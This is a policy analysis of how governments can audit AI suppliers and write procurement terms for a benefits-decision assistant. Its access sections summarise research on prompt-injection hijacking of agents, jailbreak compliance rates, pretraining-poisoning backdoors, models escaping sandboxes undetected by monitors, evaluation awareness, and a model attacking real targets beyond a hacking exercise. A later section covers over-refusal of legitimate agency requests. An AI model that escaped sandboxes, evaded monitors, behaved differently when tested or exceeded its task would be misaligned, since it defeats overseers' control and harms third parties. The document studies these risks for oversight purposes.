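How far a government can check a supplier's account of its model's ancestry and behaviour depends on what the examiner is allowed to see. Researchers usually distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they disagree about what "grey-box" means. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to a running system's records, such as its logs and the documents it searched, but nothing from inside the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for a partial view of the model's internal states and permission to train it further. A ministry promised "grey-box access" could receive either, so it does better to name the materials it wants.

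### Queries only

An examiner who can only question a model can measure how well it does a job and how often it fails in the situations tested. Suppose the ministry has its chatbot draft 1,000 test letters and finds no serious error. The true rate of serious errors is probably below 3 in 1,000, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of tests. If the ministry sends 100,000 letters a year, up to 300 could still contain a serious error. With 10,000 clean tests, the limit falls to 30, provided the test letters resemble the real ones.

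Governments have tested Chinese open-weight models largely in this way. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. CAISI also built agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common technique to bypass safety training, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The agent result matters more to a ministry whose chatbot reads citizens' emails, since anybody can put instructions in an email.

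The commerce secretary presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. They are not a judgment on open-weight models in general, because the American group included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anyone can download the DeepSeek models and rerun the public benchmarks, but not the private ones that CAISI built.

CAISI's later reports focus more on capability. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that open-weight Chinese model as capable as GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and called its safeguards and security "mixed". In July, British and American testers examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 32.2% on a hacking benchmark, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack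 ability, study shows*).

These figures would not reveal a behaviour that appears only in response to a cue nobody tried. A November report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. According to *Expanding External Access*, testing a service from outside is also limited because the provider's filters can hide what the model can do, and query limits can leave too few answers for reliable statistics.

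### Logs and written reasoning

Logs help after something has gone wrong. If an applicant complains about a letter, the ministry can see which rules the chatbot retrieved, what instructions it was following and what it wrote. It may find that the chatbot retrieved last year's handbook. A log can't show how the chatbot would handle a case that hasn't come up yet.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, though some developers pass on only a summary. This text is becoming a poorer guide to how the model reached its answer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, published new measurements on 2 December 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in detail. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems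 that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

UK AISI also tested monitors that saw only a model's actions. It asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The testers used a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models possible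 to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### Weights

A ministry that holds the weights can run as many tests as it likes on its own machines, without a provider's filter. It can also confirm that the model in use is the one that passed, because any change to the file changes its digital fingerprint. With an online service, it has no such proof. The ministry can also read the probability that the model assigns to a particular reply, which helps when the reply is too rare to measure easily by counting answers.

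Nobody can yet tell from a model's weights how it will behave. Anthropic, which has complete access to its own models, uses tools that interpret a model's internal activity while it works. In 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, those tools linked an internal sign that the model was treating the situation as a test to a specific choice it made. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The tools can still add to what a model's text shows, since Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Mythos 5, did not always put such awareness into words. A ministry with the weights of somebody else's model would have worse tools and know less about how the developer trained it.

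### Training code and training data

Research on data poisoning shows why an examiner might want to inspect the training data too. An attacker puts documents on the public web, a developer collects them along with billions of others, and the model learns to misbehave when a certain cue appears, a flaw researchers call a backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.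 Gibberish is a crude kind of harm, and the team did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test that, with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained each model further on clean data to make it an agent that types commands on a computer. The agent was meant to download and run the attacker's program whenever a request mentioned a file path containing a certain company's name. The largest model did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, and the smallest on 13.1%. None of the models did so on ordinary requests for commands. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general ability tests, against 58.3% for a clean one.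 These models are far smaller than commercial ones, but the attack worked better on the larger ones tested.

The code and data for the later training were sound, so an examiner who read only those would have found nothing wrong. Training code on its own shows which filters and rewards the developer chose, but it is much more useful together with the data and saved intermediate versions of the model. Souly's team had all three for Pythia, a fully open model, so they could restart its training at the halfway point, add poisoned text and observe the effect. An examiner could use the same method to test whether a suspect set of documents causes a fault, though this would be very expensive for a large model.

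With access to the training data, a government can answer specific questions well, such as whether the chatbot learned its outdated housing-benefit rule from an old handbook. Finding poisoned documents is harder because the examiner doesn't know what they look like. In the stronger version of Hu's attack, each document read like an ordinary changelog or forum answer. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents and a filter removed 90% of them, the remaining 250 would be as many as Souly's attack needed. If they were as long as Souly's and hidden among the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, they would make up about one token in 36 million. Nobody has shown that so few documents would work on a model of that size, but it would be unwise to assume they would fail.

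### The developer's test records

Developers test their models far more than any customer can, often with the safeguards switched off, and their records can show which failures they knew about and when. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, had some of this information for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1: scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire, an interview with a member of staff, and ten business days of queries with the model's reasoning visible. METR was assessing how far the model could automate AI research. Few ministries need to know that, but a public buyer could request the same kind of package. METR refers readers to a later assessment of the next model, which drew on much more internal information. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries of both assessments before METR approved them.

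Some checks are possible only for the developer. In four incidents, Anthropic's models reached the real internet during hacking exercises that were meant to be offline. Anthropic then searched its test transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model from the same company did the reviewing, and the search covered only internet access, not other kinds of failure.

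According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a developer trained a model, and what they do get depends on the developer's goodwill.

### When a model suspects a test

A buyer normally accepts a system after a trial, assuming it will behave the same way afterwards. UK AISI's December findings, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), undermine that assumption. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

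A model can consider the possibility that it is being checked without believing it, and the figure doesn't show that the model behaved any better as a result. But the examiner can't tell whether a clean result means that the model is well behaved in general or only when it thinks someone is checking.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other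 companies, and advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought it was in a simulation.

Publishing the weights does not stop a model from recognizing a test, because the signs are in the test itself and are the same whether the model runs on the ministry's servers or the developer's. Less capable open-weight models may recognize tests less often. An examiner who has the weights can also look for signs that a model suspects a test without saying so, though Anthropic's 43% figure shows the limits of this method.

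Acceptance tests are less reliable when a model can tell it is being tested, but some are affected more than others. A trial built from last year's real letters looks like ordinary work, so it is still a fair measure of drafting. Testing whether an agent would misuse its access requires staging an opportunity to do so, and a model is most likely to recognise this kind of test. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for continuous evaluation because even a flawless test before release captures only a single moment.

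### Hidden failures and open weights

In a July letter, Nvidia and more than 230 other companies warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. This is true for most buyers, although UK AISI, an outsider, caught a closed model failing badly in the hacking exercise. UK AISI had a version without the usual safeguards, which an ordinary ministry would not get, and no customer could have searched Anthropic's transcripts.

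Open weights let more people inspect a model, which is a real advantage, but someone still has to look in the right place to find poisoning. Hu's poisoned models passed ordinary tests as well as the clean one did, and having the weights alone would not have shown a buyer that they were poisoned.

That advantage comes with risks. The publisher of an open-weight model can't recall it. That would have helped a ministry during the suspension of Anthropic's models in June, but if researchers found a backdoor, every office with a copy would have to learn of it and replace the file itself. According to Congress's report, much of the use of Chinese open-weight models in the American economy is also hard to track.

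Anyone can also train the safeguards out of a downloaded model. This endangers the public more than the ministry, which does not want to remove them. In the July tests, according to TechInformed, the agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directed it and gave it a way in. Closed models were more capable in the same exercise, but their developers can watch for such use and close accounts. The safeguards on closed models can fail too. The UK government reports that its institute found ways to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, though finding a general method took several hours with a later generation of models, up from minutes with an earlier one.

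The third risk is that nobody may be answerable. A company that gives its weights away signs no contract with the ministry, so unless an integrator takes on that responsibility, the ministry has nobody to report faults to or demand records from. Government security reviews may not cover these models either. Will reported in August that the White House planned to review only closed models, though officials said that could change.

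For a ministry's own assurance, I would put less weight on whether a model is open than the letter does. A closed model whose developer allows unfiltered tests and opens its records can be easier to vouch for than an open-weight model whose publisher explains nothing. Without that access, the open-weight model is easier to check, because the ministry can at least test it freely and keep it from changing.

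### Which assurance needs which access

| What the ministry wants to know | Access it needs | What it still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model do this job well? | Queries, using the ministry's own cases | How often rare errors occur |
| What happened in this incident? | Logs | Why the model did it |
| Is this the model that passed the test? | Weights, or an outside check of the developer's version records | Whether the test was good enough |
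| Where did this fault come from? | Training data, plus the code and saved versions to confirm the cause | Faults nobody has noticed |
| Which failures has the developer seen? | Internal test records | Failures it never looked for |
| Could the model misbehave on a hidden cue? | All of the above, and they only lower the risk | Whether a cue exists |

Even with a fully open model, a ministry can't do the checks in the second row unless it keeps logs, and even complete logs don't help with those in the fourth. The combination of access a government needs should therefore depend on what the system is used for. If it drafts letters that an official reads before sending, tests on real files and good logs may be enough. If a chatbot helps decide benefits, somebody also needs to be able to trace a suspected bias back to the data.

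An agent that can run commands in the ministry's systems raises the question in the last row, which inspection cannot answer. Hu and colleagues recommend giving such an agent as few permissions as possible and having software or a person approve risky commands before they run. The sandbox results show that a monitor will miss some risky commands, so limiting permissions matters more than monitoring.

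## Which purchasing criteria could require auditability and safety?

A ministry gets the kinds of access described above only if the supplier grants them, and it can bargain for them best before it signs the contract, while suppliers still want the order. It could therefore give preference to suppliers who provide evidence about the system on offer, such as its results on the ministry's own cases, rather than to products with a label such as "open-source", "domestic" or "certified".

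A label still helps if it makes evidence easier to get, as full openness does for training data.

### How rarely contracts ask for evidence

Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah in *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). They found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These are shares of provisions, so they don't show how many contracts lacked such terms, and one strong testing clause in a long contract would barely raise the percentages. But a missing term can affect an agency for years, because some of the contracts run for a decade or more.

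Kim and Kesari propose standard contract clauses based on NIST's risk framework, and reviews that become stricter as the risk rises. They also want every AI supplier to fill in a fact sheet before winning or renewing a contract. Covering renewals matters because, as they note, states also acquire AI when they renew broader technology contracts that now include it. Because suppliers fill in the fact sheets themselves, someone has to check them.

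Others reach a similar position from different starting points. Open Future calls for a practical ability to inspect software. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, has mostly argued about what the government should not test for, but its analyst Quinn Anex-Ries told Will that the final GSA clause laid "a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, wants requirements that contractors and the reasonably educated public can understand. That is a good rule for drafting any criterion, and it favors "wrong on no more than 4% of these claims", which anyone can understand, over "trustworthy AI", which nobody can score consistently.

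### The GSA clause, term by term

The GSA clause already gives American agencies several rights to evidence, though each has gaps.

Agencies have only a narrow right to documentation. Contractors must provide documentation and testing methods on request, but Will reports that this duty concerns the "unbiased AI principles", which the clause no longer lists and which now appear only in an executive order. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors must also supply documentation when compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model. Neither duty clearly covers the training data or the developer's own safety tests, so an agency that wants those has to write its own term.

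The right to run tests is stronger. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that recommends parts of the clause to private companies, the government may run automated benchmarks on the version of the system that its users get. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. A test of the model alone would miss how the supplier's filters, instructions and document search affect the answers. But the clause sets no pass mark and doesn't require agencies to test. If an agency found that its chatbot got 8% of benefit questions wrong, the contract would contain no error limit to hold the supplier to unless the agency had added one.

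The seven-day notice of harmful model changes must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm the contractor found. Zava points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem. If a supplier updates a benefits assistant that handles 400 claims each working day and notices three weeks later that accuracy has fallen, the agency could hear about it four weeks after the update, when the assistant has already processed about 8,000 claims. A supplier that runs no tests may never identify a problem, so the term burdens careless suppliers less than careful ones.

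A separate paragraph covers model replacement. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. Developers sometimes give more time. Zava mentions that Anthropic announced the retirement of one Claude model 61 days ahead. The agency still needs to have test cases ready, or it will spend the 30 days writing them.

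The clause also requires the contractor to give the agency a summary of an AI agent's recorded steps, the documents it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. But this applies only "to the extent" that the system records these things, so a contractor whose agent keeps poor records can comply with a poor summary. The drafters sensibly warn that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

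Suspension is the government's strongest right under the clause. The June draft allowed it until the contractor fixed a performance problem, while the final text allows it at any time. If the government ends the contract for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order, according to Will. Suspending the assistant still requires staff to take over its work, so an agency that has reassigned its caseworkers may be unable to use the right.

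### What the EU model clauses leave blank

The European Commission has sponsored voluntary model clauses that public bodies can attach to contracts for AI. The version for high-risk systems, which would suit an assistant that helps decide benefits, follows the requirements of the EU AI Act. Under these clauses, the supplier must write technical documentation and keep it current, build the system to log events automatically, and cooperate with audits.

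These terms cover more than GSA's, but a ministry has to do much of the work itself. It needs someone to read the logs, and a right to audit is of little use if it has no auditor and no money to hire one. Documentation can also be limited, because an integrator that built on another company's model can document only what that company has told it.

The biggest gap in the EU model clauses for AI procurement concerns quality. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement-law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells examined the version published on 5 March 2025. He calls Article 8, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, "an empty shell" because it leaves all the substance to two annexes, one blank and the other almost blank. A ministry that used the clauses unchanged would have a contract that requires accuracy without specifying how much. Sanchez-Graells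 thinks the clauses can't improve much until someone pays for a library of well-developed options for each annex.

The Society for Computers & Law, a professional association, has published commercial AI clauses that include two requirements worth borrowing. The supplier must provide a way to stop the system and must restore an earlier version if the current one malfunctions. But many of the other duties depend on "Good Industry Practice", which the parties have to define themselves.

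### Evidence that state safety laws produce

Several American states now require the largest AI developers to produce documents that public buyers could also use. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework for how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

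A ministry can read the published frameworks, but California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so the ministry has to ask the supplier for them. A contract could require the supplier to send a copy of any incident report about the model the ministry uses, on the same day the supplier files it with the state. It could also require the full text of each annual audit, under a duty of confidence. This would add little work for the supplier, which has to prepare the documents anyway.

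The documents would help less with ordinary mistakes. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as harm involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If an assistant wrongly refused housing benefit to a thousand families, the harm would fall far outside that definition. A good framework may show that a developer tests carefully and keeps records, but it would not prove to the ministry that the model handles housing rules well.

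The laws also don't cover smaller developers or public ones such as the Swiss institutions behind Apertus. A ministry that gave points only for audits under these laws would create another preference for large American companies. It should accept equivalent evidence, such as a review by its own examiner.

### A specification for a benefits-decision assistant

Suppose a ministry receives 100,000 housing-benefit claims a year and wants an AI assistant to read each one, recommend granting or refusing it, and draft the reasons. An official makes every final decision. The specification below combines terms from the GSA and EU clauses with pass marks and consequences. The numbers are illustrative, and a real ministry should first measure how often its own officials make mistakes.

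A public testing body that works for several ministries does most of the checking, and the ministry pays it.

| Minimum requirement | Proof | Who checks | If the bid fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The ministry may test the exact version on offer, before the award and throughout the contract | A working test account and the model developer's written consent | Testing body | The ministry rejects the bid |
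| 2. No more than 4% of recommendations are wrong, with no statistically significant gap between two named groups of claimants | Results on 3,000 past claims that the bidder has never seen | Testing body, using answers that experienced officials agreed beforehand | The ministry rejects the bid, but allows a retest if a technical fault spoiled the test |
| 3. The system records the model version, the rules it retrieved, its instructions, its output and the official's decision for every claim | The records of 50 trial claims | The ministry's appeals staff, who try to reconstruct each recommendation | The ministry rejects the bid |

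The second requirement is effective only if the test is large enough. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 3% of claims from one region and 5% of claims from another. With 500 claims from each region, a standard statistical test would detect the gap only about one time in three. With 1,500 from each, it would detect the gap about four times in five. If officials need half an hour to agree on the right answer to each claim, 3,000 claims take 1,500 hours, or nearly a year of one person's work. But officials can use the same answers to test every bidder, so a small supplier pays nothing towards them.

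The ministry has to remove names and other personal details from a claim before sending it to a supplier's servers. It should also hold back some claims, because a supplier that hosts its own model can see the test questions as they arrive.

Price carries 40 of the 100 points. Evidence carries the other 60.

| Scored criterion | Points | Proof | Who checks | If the proof falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
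| Accuracy beyond the minimum | 30 | The same 3,000 claims, with ten points for each percentage point below 4% | Testing body | A bid at exactly 4% gets no points |
| Ability to trace faults | 20 | The bidder explains the causes of five wrong answers, for four points each | Testing body, which picks the answers and has to be able to confirm each explanation | An unconfirmed explanation gets no points |
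| The developer's test records | 10 | The developer's own results, including failures (4 points), an outside evaluator's full report (3) and a year's incident reports (3) | Testing body, in confidence | A missing item gets no points; a falsified one disqualifies the bid |

The second criterion rewards bidders that can explain their system's faults, whatever its licence. A bidder might trace a fault to an outdated handbook that the assistant retrieved, a badly worded instruction or a passage in the training data, and has to show the examiner that source. No government seems to have scored bids this way. A ministry should try it on a small contract first, because explanations of faults inside a model may prove too hard to confirm.

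The contract terms keep the evidence up to date after the award.

| Contract term | Proof | Who checks | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The supplier runs a new version alongside the old one for 30 days before any switch | The new version passes minimum requirement 2 | Testing body | The ministry stays on the old version; if that is impossible, it suspends the assistant and the supplier pays for extra staff |
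| 2. The ministry may retest the live system at any time | Results on claims the supplier has not seen | Testing body | The supplier has 20 working days for repairs and receives no fee meanwhile |
| 3. If the ministry suspects a bias, the supplier opens the relevant data, code and records and makes its staff available | Access within 15 working days | Testing body, in confidence | Officials decide the affected claims unaided, and the ministry may end the contract |
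| 4. The supplier reports serious faults within 72 hours and passes on any report or audit that a safety law requires | The reports, and a signed yearly statement that they are complete | The ministry's contract manager | The ministry withholds part of the fee; concealment ends the contract |
| 5. The ministry may suspend the assistant at once; at the end of the contract, the supplier hands over all records and deletes the ministry's data | One working day a year without the assistant, and a written list of what the supplier deleted | The ministry, with an outside auditor for the deletion | The ministry keeps the last 10% of the fee |

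GSA requires only "reasonable efforts" to provide access to a new model, but here the ministry can refuse the switch. An integrator can offer that right only if it has a matching agreement with the developer or holds the weights itself. The 20 days for repairs address ACT's complaint that GSA's June draft did not guarantee suppliers any time to fix a failure.

The list of deletions should include more than the files that the ministry uploaded. The GSA clause names "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches" among the things a contractor must delete, which covers what a model has learned from government data as well as the data itself. (Embeddings are the lists of numbers that a search system uses to find similar texts.)

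### Scoring an opaque bid and an inspectable one

Bid A offers a closed model from a large developer for 100. Bid B offers a service built on a fully open model for 115. Both meet the minimum requirements.

| | Points available | Bid A (opaque) | Bid B (inspectable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (100 against 115) | 40 | 40.0 | 34.8 |
| Accuracy (2.0% wrong against 2.2%) | 30 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Tracing faults (one of five against four) | 20 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
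| Developer's test records | 10 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 100 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

System A traced one fault to an old handbook in the ministry's files, but its developer wouldn't let the examiner look for the others in the training data. A's developer is large and employs outside evaluators, so it has better test records than System B's developer, which has only its own results.

B wins by 1.8 points and could have charged up to 121 before losing. But B made 66 mistakes on the 3,000 claims and A made 60, and if B had made six more, A would have won by 0.2 points. A difference of six claims in 3,000 could easily be luck. A ministry could deal with this by treating accuracy scores as equal when they differ by less than the margin of error.

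A could also have won by giving the examiner more access. If its developer had let the examiner search the training data in confidence, and the examiner had explained three more faults as a result, A would have scored 83. The developer would not have had to publish anything or change A's licence. Under an open-source preference, a bidder with a closed product can improve its position only by changing the product's licence, and under a domestic preference, a foreign bidder usually can't improve its position at all.

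### Can public buyers act as AI regulators?

Sanchez-Graells argues that governments have left public bodies' purchase and use of AI largely unregulated, making procurement a regulatory gatekeeper by default, "a role it cannot effectively carry out".

Part of the argument is that a contract relying on "Good Industry Practice" demands skill from the buyer, who has to know which technical standards to name and then check that the supplier follows them. Checking is especially hard when the standard lets the supplier assess itself. Suppliers also nearly always have the stronger negotiating position. Sanchez-Graells warns that a supplier could accept wording that favours the customer and then make it ineffective through the technical definitions. Model clauses settle who does what and who pays, but not how the work should be done, and Sanchez-Graells wants binding external standards for that.

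A ministry isn't independent either. If it bought the assistant to clear a backlog, its managers have a reason to choose an easy test and to delay suspending a system they publicly promised would work. FedRAMP authorised Microsoft's GCC High cloud suite despite its reviewers' doubts, which shows how hard it is to refuse a product that agencies already use. Claimants affected by the assistant can't easily make up for this, because they are not parties to the contract and normally can't force the ministry to use its right to an audit.

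The specification above addresses some of these points. It sets a number where the EU annex leaves a blank, and the supplier can't weaken "4% of these claims" by how it defines a term. But the ministry still had to choose the number, and without the testing body it would have nobody to judge whether an explanation of a fault is true.

A shared testing body would supply much of the missing expertise. The existing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, mainly study dangerous capabilities and security, so a body that tests systems for ordinary government use would also need people who know subjects such as housing law and tax rules, perhaps on loan from the ministries. It would be more independent than the ministry's own project team, provided its budget didn't depend on approving systems.

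Central purchasing would spread the cost of drafting contracts and give the buyer more bargaining power. Kim and Kesari cite a collection of more than 600 state AI contracts with a median value of about $1 million, which is too small to make a large developer change its terms. A joint contract for thirty states might be large enough. But, as the Federation of American Scientists warns, joint purchasing can lock many governments into the same terms, including weak ones, and a central buyer can't know what error rate is acceptable in each state's benefit system.

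Legislation could make the tests compulsory, so a ministry in a hurry couldn't drop them, and could give claimants rights of their own. This option is closest to what Sanchez-Graells wants, but it is also the slowest. Kim and Kesari favour contract terms partly because states can adopt them without passing new AI laws. The two approaches are compatible, since a ministry can put an error limit in next month's contract and a legislature can later write the limits that worked into legislation.

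Sanchez-Graells is right that a contract cannot replace a regulator, and a ministry without expert help will probably fill in the annexes badly. But regulators don't have the ministry's past claims or its officials' knowledge of which mistakes hurt people, so even with good outside standards, someone in the ministry would have to help write the test.

### Trade secrets

Developers regard training data, code and test results as trade secrets. GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation requirements, as Crowell & Moring noted. A general exemption lets suppliers decide what counts as secret, and they have a strong incentive to define it broadly.

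Under the specification, suppliers would show material to an examiner without having to publish it. The examiner could read it on the developer's premises, take no copies and report only a conclusion. Developers would reasonably want examiners barred from working for their rivals for some years afterwards. A developer that still withholds something should have to state what kind of material it is withholding and why it can't share it. California's SB 53 similarly lets a developer remove trade secrets from its published framework, but the developer has to describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

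Confidential inspection prevents a claimant's lawyer, a journalist or a rival developer from looking for faults that the examiner might have missed. At the least, secrecy should not extend to individual decisions. A claimant who appeals should receive the record that the third minimum requirement creates, including the rules that the assistant used and the reasons it drafted.

### Suppliers who refuse to bid

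Some companies will not accept these conditions. In August PSC, the contractors' association, told GSA that the June draft's compliance burdens were too heavy and asked it to phase the clause in. PSC also called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. The developer behind an integrator's bid may refuse testing too, so the specification asks for the developer's written consent with the bid. That way the ministry learns of a refusal before it awards the contract.

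A ministry can reduce the number of refusals by publishing the draft terms early and asking suppliers which ones they would reject and why. For example, it may learn that companies accept testing but object to unlimited liability, and change the liability term, which matters less. It can also require less of lower-risk systems. For an assistant that drafts letters for an official to check, the ministry could drop the rules on tracing faults and keep only the tests and the records. Kim and Kesari's risk-based reviews apply the same principle.

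If nobody bids for the benefits assistant even then, the ministry shouldn't automatically relax the terms. Its officials decided claims without an assistant before and can keep doing so while it waits. If a supplier invoked the American commercial-products law against such terms, the agency's best response would be to show from its own past claims how a wrong refusal harms a family.

There is little evidence yet on how many suppliers are driven away by testing rights. GSA planned to add its clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November 2026. The number of AI companies that leave the schedule over the next year, and the reasons they give, should provide some evidence.

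## Could the same criteria make government AI less safe?

Each new government inherits the right to test a chatbot, question its supplier and suspend its use. One minister might use that right to find out how often a benefits assistant makes mistakes, but a later minister might use it to punish a supplier whose model gives unwelcome answers. American purchasing policy since 2025 shows how this can happen.

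### From the "woke AI" order to the GSA clause

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes both. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

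The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when people asked it for pictures. It says the government should hesitate to regulate private models but should not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This aim is reasonable because thousands of officials could pass on the same slant without noticing it. The truth-seeking principle would fit easily into the benefits specification in the previous section. Neutrality is harder to test fairly. The only dogma the order names is one the administration opposes, so suppliers can guess which slant officials will look for.

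In December 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which gave guidance on the principles. GSA's March 2026 draft clause then included them in a harsher form. It left out the exception for judgments that the user asks for, and it let the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" without disclosing its methods. It also made contractors pay decommissioning costs if an agency ended a contract because they had breached the principles, but set no such charge for leaking government data.

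Suppose an official asks a chatbot whether a past tax cut paid for itself, and it replies that most studies found it did not. One examiner might call that answer truth-seeking and another ideological. Under the March draft, the contractor could have lost the contract and paid for the chatbot's removal without learning which answers had failed.

The October clause drops the list of principles. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. They must still supply documents tied to the principles when asked, and the government keeps its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content".

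Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the cuts with "Hallelujah". She told Will that the cuts reflect how unworkable the requirement is, technically and contractually, but that GSA could go only so far while the executive order stands. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wants the government to test for bias but worries that the word "ideological" could become a pretext for refusing to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects the shorter text to do much less harm, but he still thinks an administration with a political agenda could interpret "objectivity" broadly enough to pressure a supplier.

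The principles can also return through individual contracts. On 20 October the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent buyers templates for applying them, including standard wording for tenders and contracts. According to Harper, compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but buyers may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

### The ban on refusals

GSA's March draft also gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", though it did not require the supplier to retrain the model. The law firm Burr & Forman concluded that a supplier's safety or moderation rules could not block a lawful government task, and that GSA had clearly written the rule in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

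There is a case for such a rule, because an agency that studies diseases has good reason to ask questions that a supplier would not answer for the public. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

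But a lawful task can still be dangerous to give to a model. It may be legal to let an agent delete records without anyone's approval, but a supplier may have blocked this because the agent often deleted the wrong ones in tests. The draft would have removed the filters and terms of use that the supplier adds after training, though not any caution trained into the model itself. Those filters and terms are usually the quickest protections to change when someone discovers a new danger.

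It is unclear whether the October clause keeps the ban. The clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms, so a supplier could not use its usual policy to avoid any rule the clause sets on use. Separately, in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

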